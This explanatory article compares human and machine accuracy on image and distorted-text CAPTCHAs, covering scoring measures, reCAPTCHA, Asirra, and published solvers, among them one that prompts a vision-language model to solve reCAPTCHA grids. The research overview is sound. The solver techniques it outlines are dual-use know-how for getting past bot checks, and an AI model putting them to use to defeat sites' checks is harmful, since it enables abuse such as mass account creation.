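# How Accurately Machine-Learning Classifiers Solve Image CAPTCHAs Compared with People

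## What image CAPTCHAs ask and how accuracy is counted

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is an automated test that a website uses to tell people from programs. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) defined it as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people pass and current programs fail. Their definition requires that at least a share α of the population each succeed with a probability above β, so a high average success rate is not enough if a large group of people cannot do the test.

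Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from automating actions that are harmful when repeated many times, such as opening free email accounts, guessing passwords or voting in online polls. In 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their schools, which finished with about 21,000 votes each, while no other school reached 1,000.

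### The main visual kinds

The first CAPTCHAs used distorted text. A program draws a short string of letters or digits, bends or overlaps the characters, and adds lines or specks. The visitor then types the characters. *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, 2010) described thirteen such schemes then in wide use. eBay's had six tilted, overlapping letters, and the Russian mail service Mail.ru covered its characters with hundreds of stray outlines of other characters. Solvers (programs that answer CAPTCHAs) became able to read such text, and according to *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021), image CAPTCHAs have since largely replaced it.

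Many image CAPTCHAs show a grid of separate photographs. Asirra (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) showed twelve photographs of cats and dogs, and the visitor had to pick out the cats. Google's reCAPTCHA v2, by far the most widely used service, shows nine photographs with an instruction such as "Select all images with bicycles". In one variant, a new photograph replaces each one the visitor clicks, and the round continues until no matches are left.

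reCAPTCHA v2 also cuts one photograph into sixteen squares, four by four, and the visitor selects all the squares with, say, motorcycles. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, treat this as a different task from the grid of separate pictures, and it is. Nobody doubts that there is a motorcycle in the photograph. The difficulty lies in how far it reaches: it may fill six squares and poke a mirror into a seventh. A tile like that seventh one, with only a small part of the object in it, is a boundary tile.

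### How a program answers a grid

A classifier labels a whole image, so it suits CAPTCHAs made of separate photographs, which the solver feeds to it one tile at a time. Plesner and colleagues trained a neural network on 13 kinds of object. For each tile, the network gives a probability for each kind, and the solver selects the tile if the wanted object's probability is above 0.2. This cut-off, called the confidence threshold, is low enough that the solver can select a tile as a bus even when the network rates "car" as more likely.

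Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, illustrate how a threshold determines which tiles a solver selects. They used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, which can score how closely a picture fits any phrase. For a challenge about cars, the solver scores each tile against "a photo of cars" and "a photo of something else", then subtracts the second score from the first. A tile with a car on a road got 0.32 − 0.28 = 0.04, a building got 0.27 − 0.29 = −0.02, and an empty road scored slightly above zero. With a threshold of 0.02, the solver selects only the car. At zero it also selects the empty road, and at 0.05 it misses the car. As long as the scores of matching and non-matching tiles overlap, no threshold prevents both kinds of mistake, so researchers look for the best compromise by testing several thresholds on challenges whose answers they know.

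A detector finds where objects lie in an image, so it suits CAPTCHAs that cut one photograph into tiles. It draws a rectangle around each object it finds and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1. Sivakorn and Gottlieb discarded rectangles with confidence below 0.5, then selected every tile that was at least 10% covered by a remaining rectangle. This second step can select a wrong tile even when the detector has identified the object correctly. In one of their examples, the detector found a motorcycle with confidence 0.71, but the rectangle covered 55.4% of a tile that showed only road, because the motorcycle did not fill the rectangle. Plesner and colleagues instead used a model that traces the object's outline, and selected every tile the outline touched.

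A vision-language model is a general model that can follow written instructions about a picture, so it needs only a description of the puzzle and no special training. Sivakorn and Gottlieb instructed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to list the objects visible in each tile before considering the keyword, and then to judge whether the wanted object was among them. For the cut-up photograph, the model had to estimate what percentage of each square the object covered and select every square above zero. This is still a threshold, but the wording of the instructions ("any visible trace") sets it, so whoever writes them can change it.

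### Three measures called "accuracy"

Tile accuracy is the share of individual tiles that a program or person judges correctly. It overstates how well they do on the whole challenge. On a nine-tile grid with three matches, a program that selects nothing gets six tiles right, or 67%, but never passes.

A challenge is one puzzle with one answer, and a session is the series of challenges a visitor gets before the service admits or refuses them. Challenge accuracy is the share of challenges answered by selecting every correct tile and no others. Session pass rate is the share of sessions that end with the visitor admitted, however many challenges that took.

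Papers on solvers sometimes also report how often the network's top label for an image is correct. The network of Plesner and colleagues chose the right label out of 13 for 82.4% of images, yet their solver got through every session. This figure differs from tile accuracy because mistaking a bus for a car does not affect the answer when the challenge asks for bicycles.

If a solver judges each tile correctly with probability *p*, and a mistake on one tile doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, its accuracy on a challenge of *n* tiles is *p*ⁿ. At 95% per tile, that gives about 63% on nine tiles (0.95⁹) and 44% on sixteen (0.95¹⁶). To get 90% of nine-tile challenges right, a solver would need almost 99% accuracy per tile. Golle, in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, reported a classifier that told cats from dogs with 82.7% accuracy and put its chance of solving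 a twelve-photograph challenge at 10.3%, which matches the formula to within rounding.

The assumption that mistakes on different tiles are independent is reasonable for separate photographs, though not perfect, because a classifier that is weak on bridges will make several mistakes whenever the challenge is about bridges. The assumption is doubtful for one photograph cut into squares. A detector that overlooks the motorcycle gets every motorcycle tile wrong, so its mistakes are concentrated in a few challenges. If a solver makes four mistakes in each sixteen-tile challenge it fails and none in the others, a tile accuracy of 95% means that it fails one challenge in five. Its challenge accuracy is then 80%, whereas *p*ⁿ gives 44%.

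The service may also accept answers that the definition counts as wrong. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016), in *I Am Robot*, gave deliberately faulty answers to an earlier reCAPTCHA, in which the visitor compared nine candidate pictures with a sample. An answer still passed if it added one wrong picture to the right ones, or if it left out one right picture when there were more than two right pictures. An answer with both faults failed. When the researchers sent 700 challenges to a paid service staffed by people, 258 of the answers matched exactly and 321 would have passed. Sivakorn and Gottlieb count only exact matches and therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

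### What repeated attempts do

A program that fails can try again. If it passes each challenge with probability *q*, it fails *k* challenges in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so its chance of passing at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The table shows the results of both formulas for four tile accuracies.

| Tile accuracy | Nine tiles, one attempt | Sixteen tiles, one attempt | Sixteen tiles, up to five attempts |
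|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 3% | 13% |
| 90% | 39% | 19% | 64% |
| 95% | 63% | 44% | 94% |
| 99% | 91% | 85% | over 99.9% |

Designers therefore consider a CAPTCHA broken even if programs pass it far less often than people do. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) calls a CAPTCHA broken if a program passes even 5% of the time, and cites a convention that programs should pass no more than once in 10,000 attempts. *CAPTCHA Types and Breaking Techniques* (Tariq, Khan and colleagues, 2023), a survey, gives a looser rule than that convention, with people passing more than 90% of the time and programs less than 1%.

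The retry formula holds only if attempts are independent, meaning that *q* stays the same on every try regardless of earlier failures. It also assumes that one success is enough. People's attempts, at least, are not independent. In the original reCAPTCHA, where visitors typed words from scanned books, von Ahn and colleagues found a success rate of 96.1% over more than a billion responses, but only 89.9% among visitors who had just failed and tried again within 30 seconds. If 96.1% is taken as the first-try rate, independent attempts would result in about 1.5 visitors in a thousand failing twice in a row, but the measured retry rate implies nearly 4. Presumably whatever caused the first failure, such as poor English or a bad screen, was still there.

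Services can break the assumption on purpose. Sivakorn and colleagues noticed that several wrong answers in a short time brought harder challenges. A service can also require more than one success. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues pointed out that a program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. And reCAPTCHA uses signals such as cookies and browsing history to decide whether to serve another challenge, so a session pass rate never measures only how well a solver recognises pictures.

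### Where the right answer comes from

Calculating any of these percentages requires a reference answer, the answer counted as correct. A program that draws distorted text already has a record of the letters, but someone has to supply the answer for photographs. It can come with the picture, as in Asirra, whose cat and dog photos came from the pet-adoption site Petfinder. An annotator can also label the challenges by hand, as one did for the 1,000 that Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected. Their reference answers are one person's reading of the pictures, and Google's own may differ.

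A service can also build reference answers from its visitors' replies. The original reCAPTCHA showed two words, a control word with a known answer and an unknown word that text-recognition software had failed to read. If the visitor got the control word right, the system counted the reply to the unknown word as a vote. Each human reply counted as one vote and each software guess as half, and a spelling needed 2.5 votes to be accepted. Von Ahn and colleagues compared the results with professional transcriptions of 24,080 words from old newspapers and found 216 errors, an accuracy of 99.1%. Reference answers can be wrong too, since the professional transcriptions originally contained 189 errors, which the researchers corrected. Sivakorn and colleagues suspected that the photograph version also mixed known and unknown pictures, because it accepted a few answers with two right and two wrong selections.

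Sometimes there is no reference answer. Bursztein and colleagues collected CAPTCHAs from live websites without knowing the solutions, so they showed each one to three people and measured how often the three gave the same answer. From this agreement they computed an "optimistic solving accuracy", which counts all three people as right if they agree, two as right if there are two different answers, and one as right if there are three. The measure is optimistic because three people can misread a smudged letter in the same way, and three different answers can all be wrong. For eBay's CAPTCHAs, however, the estimate was 93%, below the 98.5% in eBay's own records. The researchers attribute this to eBay's customers being able to ask for a new image when they disliked the first. Agreement is a usable substitute for accuracy, but a gap of a few points between an agreement figure and a true accuracy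 may not reflect a real difference in performance.

### Why a picture is hard

Solvers and people fail on pictures for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that the picture has lost detail because it is blurred or too small. Sivakorn and colleagues note that even people may be unable to make out some of reCAPTCHA's thumbnails. A sharper copy helps. When they found larger versions of 2,909 of their roughly 7,000 pictures, the pass rate of their best image-labelling service rose from 58% to 61.2%.

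A tile may be sharp and still lack the context needed to identify what it shows. A strip of black rubber, for example, could belong to a motorcycle, a car or a bin. Seeing the neighbouring tiles would settle the question, but higher resolution would not. This lack of context handicaps a classifier that receives the tiles one by one far more than it does a person or a detector, which both have the whole photograph to work from. Boundary tiles remain difficult even with the full view, because the solver still has to decide whether the rule counts a thin sliver of tyre as "a square with a motorcycle".

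It therefore belongs with the remaining source of difficulty, an unclear category. Sivakorn and Gottlieb found that their vision-language model and their annotator labeled some tiles showing box trucks differently in "bus" and "cars" challenges. They also mention motorcycle riders, whose tiles a visitor might reasonably include. A sharper or wider photograph would not resolve these cases. When attentive people label an image differently, the image is ambiguous, and a "mistake" on it may only be a disagreement with whoever wrote the reference answer. If people split six to four over a picture, no single answer can match more than six in ten of them.

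## Distorted text: the first measured comparisons with people

Researchers compared the accuracy of people and machines on distorted text years before they did so on grids of photographs. Text CAPTCHAs are simpler to score because the whole string is either right or wrong. However, the human scores are less reliable than they appear, because they depend on who read the text and where the reference answers came from.

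### How often three people agree

Bursztein and colleagues collected about 318,000 answers to CAPTCHAs from 21 schemes, 13 visual and 8 spoken. Most answers came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker typed answers to 39 images in a row and earned 2 to 50 cents for the set. The remaining answers came from an underground service whose staff solve CAPTCHAs in bulk for half a cent each.

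Each image went to three Mechanical Turk workers. On average, all three typed the same answer for 71% of the images, while 23% received two different answers and 6% received three. For the spoken CAPTCHAs, all three agreed only 31% of the time. Agreement on images varied widely between sites. All three workers agreed on 93% of the images from the payment company Authorize.net, which used five lightly speckled characters, but on only 35% of Mail.ru's cluttered images.

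The 71% figure is how often three people all agreed on an answer, not one person's accuracy. Suppose each person reads an image correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and two people who misread it never type the same wrong string. All three then agree only if they all read it correctly, which happens with probability *p*³, so *p* is the cube root of 0.71, or about 89%.

The researchers' "optimistic solving accuracy", which treats the most common of the three answers as right (or any one of them, if all three differ), was 87% over the thirteen visual schemes. The two results are close because, under the assumptions just made, the optimistic method gives *p* + (1 − *p*)³/3, and at *p* = 0.89 the extra term adds less than 0.05 percentage points. The method therefore overstates accuracy very little, as long as people's mistakes don't coincide.

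| Scheme | All three workers agree | Cube root | Estimate by Bursztein and colleagues | Their estimate for the underground service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize.net | 93% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| eBay | 82% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Slashdot | 68% | 88% | 87% | 76% |
| Microsoft | 53% | 81% | 80% | 88% |
| reCAPTCHA | 43% | 75% | 75% | 72% |
| Mail.ru | 35% | 70% | 70% | 61% |

The cube root assumes that all images are equally hard, and they aren't. With a single *p* of 0.89, three people should give three different answers for about 3% of images, but the workers did so for nearly 6%. Because mistakes are concentrated on the harder images, the cube root somewhat overestimates average accuracy. For example, if people read half the images perfectly and the other half with 60% accuracy, their average accuracy is 80%, but three of them agree on 61% of the images, and the cube root of that is 85%.

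### What the eBay records say about paid workers

Only eBay's own records allow a check against real use. In a week of November 2009, eBay's visitors failed a little over 200,000 of nearly 14 million CAPTCHAs, an accuracy of 98.5%, compared with an estimated 93% for the Mechanical Turk workers. Bursztein and colleagues regard the 5.5-point gap as reassuringly small. By these figures, though, the workers' error rate was more than four times that of eBay's visitors, at 7 mistakes per 100 CAPTCHAs compared with 1.5.

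Estimating accuracy from workers' agreement can't explain this gap, because shared mistakes are known to make such estimates too high, and this one was too low. Language doesn't explain it either. Native and non-native English speakers both scored about 93.5% on eBay's images, and the underground service's staff, a separate group, scored 93%.

The remaining explanation is the circumstances in which people solved the CAPTCHAs. The researchers suggested that eBay's visitors could skip images they disliked, and a small amount of skipping could explain the difference. If visitors skipped only images they would otherwise have got wrong, skipping 5.6% of all images would raise their accuracy from 93% to 98.5%. Real visitors can't predict their mistakes that well, so they would have to skip more. Motivation probably matters too, because a visitor who fails has to do another CAPTCHA, whereas the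 researchers did not know the right answers and so could hardly have withheld pay for wrong ones.

Paid workers are therefore a usable but rough baseline, and on eBay's scheme their results understate customers' accuracy. The gap may differ on other schemes because eBay's images were among the easier ones, but the study has no comparable records for Mail.ru or reCAPTCHA to test this.

Measured human accuracy can also depend on which workers are hired. Mechanical Turk workers scored 11 points higher than the underground service on Slashdot's images, but 8 points lower on Microsoft's.

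The Mechanical Turk workers were not typical web users, either. Their average age was about 29, over 72% reported at least a bachelor's degree, and Tamil was the most common native language (40%), ahead of English (32%). Native language mattered most for schemes built on English words. On reCAPTCHA's scanned words, native English speakers scored 77% and needed 9.4 seconds, while non-native speakers scored 74% and needed 12.8 seconds.

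A fair comparison between people and a machine has to apply the same rule about skipping to both. If people may skip images they find hard, as on eBay, the solver should be allowed to skip images too.

### Look-alike characters

Some mistakes have little to do with care or pay, because the characters themselves look alike. In many fonts a lower-case l, a capital I and the digit 1 are close to a plain vertical stroke. The letters c, o, s, v, w, x and z have nearly the same shape in upper and lower case and differ mainly in size. *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed, 2018) notes that Latin script has many such pairs, which readers tell apart by size and position on the line. A CAPTCHA that stretches, tilts and shifts its characters removes those clues.

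Adjacent characters can also look like a different character. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020), by researchers at the AI company Vicarious, gives an example in which the letters "un" look like an "m" when viewed alone. The rest of the string rules out the "m", because that reading leaves some strokes unexplained. Vocabulary also helps with English words, since a reader who knows the word "today" won't read it as "t0day", but in a random string the reader can use only the shapes.

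Look-alike characters also violate the assumption behind the agreement estimates that people rarely make the same mistake. If an image is legible except for one character that could be an l or a 1, and three readers each guess, each is right half the time. All three type the same string in a quarter of cases, and in half of those they are all wrong. The optimistic method estimates accuracy at 75% and the cube root gives 63%, although the true accuracy is 50%. If the distortion makes nearly everyone read a 1 as an l, agreement is close to 100% even though almost every answer is wrong.

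The effect of look-alike characters on accuracy is hard to isolate. Bursztein and colleagues list three of the thirteen visual schemes, Mail.ru, reCAPTCHA and Yahoo, as mixing digits with upper- and lower-case letters. The workers' estimated accuracy averaged 78% on those three and 90% on the other ten. But Mail.ru also surrounded its characters with clutter, and reCAPTCHA used long strings. Workers still reached an estimated 98% on Authorize.net, which mixed digits with lower-case letters, so look-alikes do little harm when the distortion is mild.

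The eBay check is also limited here, because eBay's images may have contained only digits. The paper describes them as letters in one place, but as digits in its list of character sets and its account of the audio version. If they were digits, l and 1 could not be confused, and the check provides no evidence about schemes where they could be.

A website can avoid much of the trouble by leaving out the most easily confused characters or by ignoring case when it grades the answer. Researchers also choose whether to ignore case when they score an experiment. Typing "S" for "s" is an error only if case counts, so scores from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

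### Squeezing the letters together

Early solvers cut the image into single characters, then recognised each one. *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) reports that research from 2005 had already found machines better than people at recognising single distorted characters. Designers therefore concentrated on making the cutting harder, pushing the letters into one another so that programs could not find where to cut.

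Their own solver tries many possible cuts, compares each resulting piece with stored examples of characters, and gives it a confidence score. It then chooses the answer by a vote among the possible sequences of pieces. It is not a neural network, and it learned each scheme from well under 1,000 labelled images. It solved 51% of eBay's CAPTCHAs, 22% of reCAPTCHA's and 5% of Yahoo's. Yahoo's scheme showed the widest gap between people and this program, assuming people could still solve 88% of its CAPTCHAs, as Mechanical Turk workers had a few years earlier.

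The same researchers then tested people and the solver on the same kind of image at the same levels of difficulty, which the work on live websites had not done. They generated strings of six random lower-case letters in Arial and varied only the spacing, from 0 pixels to −7, where neighbouring letters overlap heavily. Mechanical Turk workers solved 2,000 images at each of the eight spacings. Because the researchers had generated the strings, they knew the right answers and did not have to estimate accuracy from agreement.

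People's accuracy fell along with the solver's as the spacing between letters shrank. When the spacing was tight enough to reduce the solver's accuracy to nearly 0%, people's was below 20%. The researchers concluded that this gap was too small for tight spacing alone to distinguish people from programs.

The human figures in this experiment exclude answers that took less than 4 seconds or more than 15, which the researchers considered probably dishonest. The upper limit may also have removed honest readers who were struggling. If so, people's true accuracy on the tightest strings was even lower than reported, which strengthens the case against this kind of distortion.

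### A network that reads the whole string

By then, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), from Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA groups, had dropped the cutting step. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network they built to read house numbers in street photographs and then tried on CAPTCHA text.

The network takes in the whole image and passes it through a series of convolutional layers. These apply small filters across the picture, and each layer picks out more complex patterns than the one before. The result is a single list of numeric features for the entire image. Several small classifiers then work from that list. One estimates how many characters there are. The others each handle one position: the first character, the second, and so on. The probability of a string *s*₁…*s*ₙ given the image *X* is

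P(*s* | *X*) = P(length = *n* | *X*) × P(*s*₁ | *X*) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *X*).

The program takes the most likely character at each position, then picks the length that gives the largest product of the length and character probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues work through an invented example, a photograph of house number 175 in which the edge of a door looks a bit like a fourth digit. The network gives a probability of 0.9 to a length of three, 0.09 to a length of four, and 0.9 to each of the digits 1, 7 and 5 in their places. The string "175" therefore scores 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The best four-digit reading, "1751", scores 0.09 × 0.9³ × 0.2, or about 0.013, where 0.2 is the probability of the final 1. The network learns during training to find and separate the characters as part of recognising them, so the program never has to decide where one digit ends and the next begins.

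For CAPTCHAs, the researchers used a version that handles up to eight characters and distinguishes upper from lower case. They trained it on millions of images from the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text and tested it on 100,000 others. It transcribed 99.8% correctly. Since one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong, the accuracy per character must have been higher, roughly 99.97% if the strings were eight characters long and mistakes were independent.

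Each input was one of the two words in a reCAPTCHA image, so the 99.8% measures only how accurately the model read individual words. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that reCAPTCHA already used other signals to judge visitors, and that their result did not mean the service as a whole had stopped working.

A case-sensitive score of 99.8% means that almost every test image contained enough information to determine the answer, at least for a model trained on millions of examples from the same generator. Such a model can learn how that generator draws look-alikes such as l and 1. When people confuse the two, the image is not necessarily ambiguous, and they may just lack practice with that generator's images.

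Goodfellow and colleagues discuss ambiguous images and faulty reference answers in connection with house numbers. On Google's internal collection of street photographs, the network got 91% right, and some of its supposed errors were errors in the reference answers. Human operators had typed the numbers from larger images, and the automatic cropping used to make the network's smaller versions sometimes cut digits off. Other pictures were ambiguous, including some with several house numbers, which an operator had joined with either a comma or a dash, chosen arbitrarily.

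Reference answers for CAPTCHA text should contain fewer errors than those for street photographs, because a program drew the distorted words. This and the greater variety of the photographs probably help explain why the network scored so much higher on the CAPTCHA text.

The house-number results also include a machine counterpart to eBay's skipping. When the network discarded the images it was least confident about, its accuracy rose from 91% on all images to 99% on the 83% it kept.

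The paper gives no human score for the CAPTCHA images. Its abstract claims performance comparable to that of human operators, and sometimes better, on both tasks, but the only human level it specifies is 98%, for house numbers. The network's 99.8% score is strong evidence that distorted text no longer stopped a well-trained network, but it doesn't alone show by how much the network beat people.

### A network trained on 500 images

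Four years later, Vicarious provided a human score for reCAPTCHA text and a very different kind of solver, the recursive cortical network, which George and colleagues described in *Science* in 2017. The network's design is inspired by the visual cortex, and it represents the outline of a character separately from its surface and the background. It looks for the combination of characters that best accounts for every stroke in the image, which lets it reject an "m" in favour of "un".

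Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that the network solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA text strings, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Accuracy rose to as much as 90% when the company tuned a model to a single style. Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017) puts people's accuracy on reCAPTCHA at 87.4% and describes the network as close to human accuracy. However, the network got 33.4% of reCAPTCHA strings wrong, more than two and a half times the 12.6% that people got wrong.

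Yousef and colleagues explain that Vicarious collected the images from live CAPTCHA services and had people label them. The human figure of 87.4% is therefore the rate at which readers matched other people's answers, and some of the 12.6% of mismatches may be the labellers' mistakes. If a single labeller of equal skill had supplied each reference answer, and mistakes never coincided, a match rate of 87.4% would correspond to an individual accuracy of √0.874, or about 93%. Neither Inside Science nor Yousef and colleagues report how many readers took part or how Vicarious recruited them. The scoring ignored case, which removes some look-alike errors but not others, such as confusing l with 1.

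The small amount of training data was the network's main attraction. The reCAPTCHA set had 500 images for training and 5,000 for testing, whereas Google's network had learned from millions. (Vicarious also advertised a 300-fold saving in training data, but that figure refers to reading text in ordinary scenes.)

The lead in data efficiency did not last. Yousef and colleagues trained a conventional convolutional network on 475 of the same 500 images and used the other 25 to check its progress. They added randomly stretched, warped and colour-inverted copies of the images to the training set. A smaller version of the network got 78.3% of the test strings right without these copies and 87.1% with them. The larger network got 87.7% right.

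That is 0.3 points above the human figure, or about 15 strings out of 5,000, which is too little to count as a lead. But the network had to get upper and lower case right, which people did not have to do, so it would presumably have been ahead on equal terms. Some of its remaining failures may reflect doubtful labels, since the reference answers came from people. That would also help explain why it stayed so far below Google's 99.8%. The other obvious reason is its much smaller training set.

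People can still read styles of distorted text they have never seen before, an advantage that none of these percentages measure. Vicarious found that convolutional networks trained on CAPTCHAs did much worse after small changes in the spacing between letters, while its own network did not. The network that scored 99.8% was tested on the same kind of image it had trained on, so a website could have forced the solver's owner to retrain it by changing the style of its CAPTCHAs.

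More recent general-purpose models can attempt a new CAPTCHA style without special training, but distorted text is still a weak point for some of them. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) compared models trained for CAPTCHAs with general models that operate a computer through its screen. The general models did much worse overall, and reading distorted text was among the tasks they did worst on.

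### The 33% figure

Some sources claim that people can read only 33% of Google's hardest distorted text, sometimes citing this figure alongside the network's 99.8%. The origin of the 33% figure is unclear, and Goodfellow and colleagues don't report it. The human estimates for reCAPTCHA described above are far higher, at 75% in 2010 and 87.4% in 2017, though neither is specific to the hardest text.

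Two machine results are suspiciously close to that human score. Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues report in their abstract that their solver scored 33.34% on reCAPTCHA, although their results section lists about 22% for both versions they tried. The recursive cortical network's error rate on reCAPTCHA was 33.4%. Someone could have misreported either figure as a human score, but that is a guess.

A human accuracy of 33% is possible, since people scored below 20% on squeezed letters. But it would be a drastic change from the reCAPTCHA of 2010, when three workers agreed on 43% of images. At 33% accuracy, three independent readers would all be right on fewer than 4%. A sound comparison of the 33% with the network's 99.8% isn't possible without knowing which images people saw and how their answers were scored.

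## Cats and dogs: the Asirra test of clear photographs

In Asirra, a CAPTCHA that Microsoft Research introduced in 2007, users pick the cats out of twelve photographs of pets. People may misread distorted text because they are careless or because a character is ambiguous, such as a stroke that could be an l or a 1. Asirra largely removes such ambiguity because hardly anyone is unsure what counts as a cat.

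The reference answers are also unusually good. Petfinder, the pet-adoption site that supplied the photographs, had over three million pictures of cats and dogs and gained nearly 10,000 more a day. People at thousands of animal shelters had already sorted them by species. They presumably knew the animals themselves, so the label doesn't depend on whether a photograph is clear enough for visitors to tell a puppy from a kitten. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a copy of the photographs, quotes the designers' claim that the challenges "have definite ground truth".

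In return for the pictures, Microsoft put an "adopt me" link under each one. The link led to the animal's Petfinder page, which could give away the answer, so clicking it cancelled the challenge, according to *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* (2009).

### What the 99.6% counts

In a study of more than 300 people, Elson and colleagues reported that people solve Asirra 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. If 99.6% were the share of whole challenges solved, participants would have misclassified only about one photograph in 3,000, which is hard to believe.

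Microsoft's patent *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit* suggests a different reading of the 99.6% figure. It describes a more forgiving way to score a CAPTCHA and gives the share of people rejected after two challenges, which was 2.8% under strict scoring and 0.4% under the more forgiving method. Since a 0.4% rejection rate means that 99.6% passed, the figure is almost certainly a session pass rate, with a second challenge allowed and some mistakes forgiven.

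If 2.8% of people fail both attempts and the attempts are independent, the failure rate for a single challenge is √0.028, or 16.7%. People therefore solve about 83% of challenges. Each challenge has twelve photographs, so their accuracy per photograph is the twelfth root of 83%, or about 98.5%.

Under the forgiving rule, a visitor who gets eleven of the twelve photographs right earns partial credit and sees another challenge, where eleven right is enough to pass. A visitor who makes two or more mistakes loses the credit and starts again. Microsoft justifies the rule by arguing that a human judge who saw someone get eleven out of twelve three times in a row would conclude that this was a person having a little trouble, and let them in.

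We can also use the rule to check the 98.5% figure. At that accuracy, 83% of people pass the first challenge outright and another 15% earn partial credit, and nearly all of that 15% pass the second. If we count every way to pass within two challenges, 0.44% of people are rejected, close to the reported 0.4%. Either people's mistakes were nearly independent of one another, or Microsoft calculated both rejection rates from a measured accuracy per photograph. In both cases, that accuracy must have been about 98.5%.

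Some of the mistakes probably involved photographs that were hard to read. The patent mentions young cats and dogs as a likely problem and proposes a way to remove such pictures. The service records which photographs a visitor gets wrong. If the visitor passes a later challenge, and so appears to be human, the service counts those errors against the photographs and stops using any with too many. This would remove mislabelled photographs as well as unclear ones. It would also favour people over programs, because photographs that are hard only for programs would stay in. The patent describes the removal as optional, so the 98.5% may reflect some mistakes on photographs that the service would later have dropped.

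### What the designers expected of programs

A program that guesses at random gets all twelve photographs right once in 4,096 tries. The designers built a simple classifier based on how much of each colour a photograph contained, and it was right 56.9% of the time. After surveying the research and asking vision experts at Microsoft, they concluded that getting above 60% would be difficult without a significant advance. A classifier that was right 60% of the time would solve one challenge in 459, or about 0.2%.

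The Asirra paper's abstract gives programs a far smaller chance, 1 in 54,000. Blind guessing does better than that on a single challenge under ordinary scoring, so the figure presumably assumes additional safeguards.

### Golle's attack

Elson and colleagues presented Asirra in October 2007. The forecast had proved wrong by March 2008, when Golle posted the paper on the classifier that got 82.7% of the photographs right.

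Golle's program reduced each photograph to a list of numbers describing its colours and textures. It then classified the photographs using support-vector machines rather than a neural network. A support-vector machine learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two groups, placing it as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Neither step required the program to find the animal or features such as its ears or muzzle.

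The classifier's 10.3% chance of solving a whole challenge was about 50 times the designers' estimate and twice the 5% at which von Ahn and colleagues consider a CAPTCHA broken. Another version of the abstract describes a single support-vector machine with 80.6% accuracy per photograph, which works out at a 7.5% chance of solving a challenge. Combining several machines added two percentage points to the accuracy per photograph but raised the chance of solving a challenge by more than a third.

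### How partial credit helped the program

Microsoft had calculated that partial credit would barely help a program guessing at random, raising its pass rate from 1 in 4,096 challenges to 1 in 3,957. Accepting every answer with at least eleven of the twelve images right would instead have raised it to 1 in 315.

But the calculation holds only for a program that can't tell cats from dogs at all. A guesser gets exactly eleven right about once in 341 challenges, and then has to do about as well on the next one. Golle's classifier would get exactly eleven right in 26% of challenges and all twelve in another 10%, so it would often earn the credit and often be able to use it. At the classifier's 82.7% accuracy, the patent's formulas give an average of one pass for every 6.5 challenges, compared with one for every 9.8 under strict scoring, so the program passes about 50% more often.

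People gain much less by that measure. At 98.5% accuracy per photograph, they need an average of 1.17 challenges to pass with partial credit and 1.20 without it. But partial credit means far fewer of them fail twice in a row and give up, which helps a website that doesn't want to lose customers. An attacker's program doesn't give up, so its owner cares only about the number of passes per attempt. Partial credit is most useful to whoever often gets eleven of the twelve photographs right, and in 2007 the designers assumed that only people would.

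Golle concluded that partial credit weakened Asirra considerably and recommended against it. He thought Asirra could still offer a good balance of security and convenience with the designers' other safeguard, a "token bucket" that rations attempts. Websites continued to use Asirra for years.

### From fur to faces

The next large improvement came in 2012, when Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, in *Cats and Dogs*, built one detector for cat faces and one for dog faces. Each detector represents a face as a main part joined by imaginary springs to eight smaller parts, so the pattern can stretch to fit different animals. Each detector scores its best match in the photograph, and a support-vector machine uses the two scores to decide between cat and dog.

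They tested the program on the 24,990 Asirra photographs that Microsoft had released to researchers, and it classified 92.9% correctly. They calculated that this gave it a 42% chance of passing a challenge on the first try. The program had trained on a separate collection of pet photographs, not on Asirra pictures, and annotators had removed animals that were badly lit, off-centre or wearing clothes from that collection. It scored 94.2% there, only 1.3 points higher than on the messier shelter photographs.

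Results on the same collection suggest why Golle's program wasn't more accurate. When Parkhi and colleagues used only texture from the whole image, their accuracy was 82.6%, almost the same as Golle's on Asirra. The match is partly luck, because the two programs used different features and different photographs. Still, using face shape alone was nearly 12 percentage points more accurate than using texture alone.

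### The Kaggle contest

In September 2013 Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, opened a contest called "Dogs vs. Cats" with photographs from Asirra. Its organisers wanted to see how well the latest methods, including deep learning, would classify them. Lopez (2013), in *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs*, reports that first prize was a $76 donation to an animal charity. Within about two weeks one entrant had reached 96.7% accuracy, while the runner-up had 85.7%. The gap raised questions about the leader's methods, and one member of the site complained that the contest would turn into a hunt for cheats.

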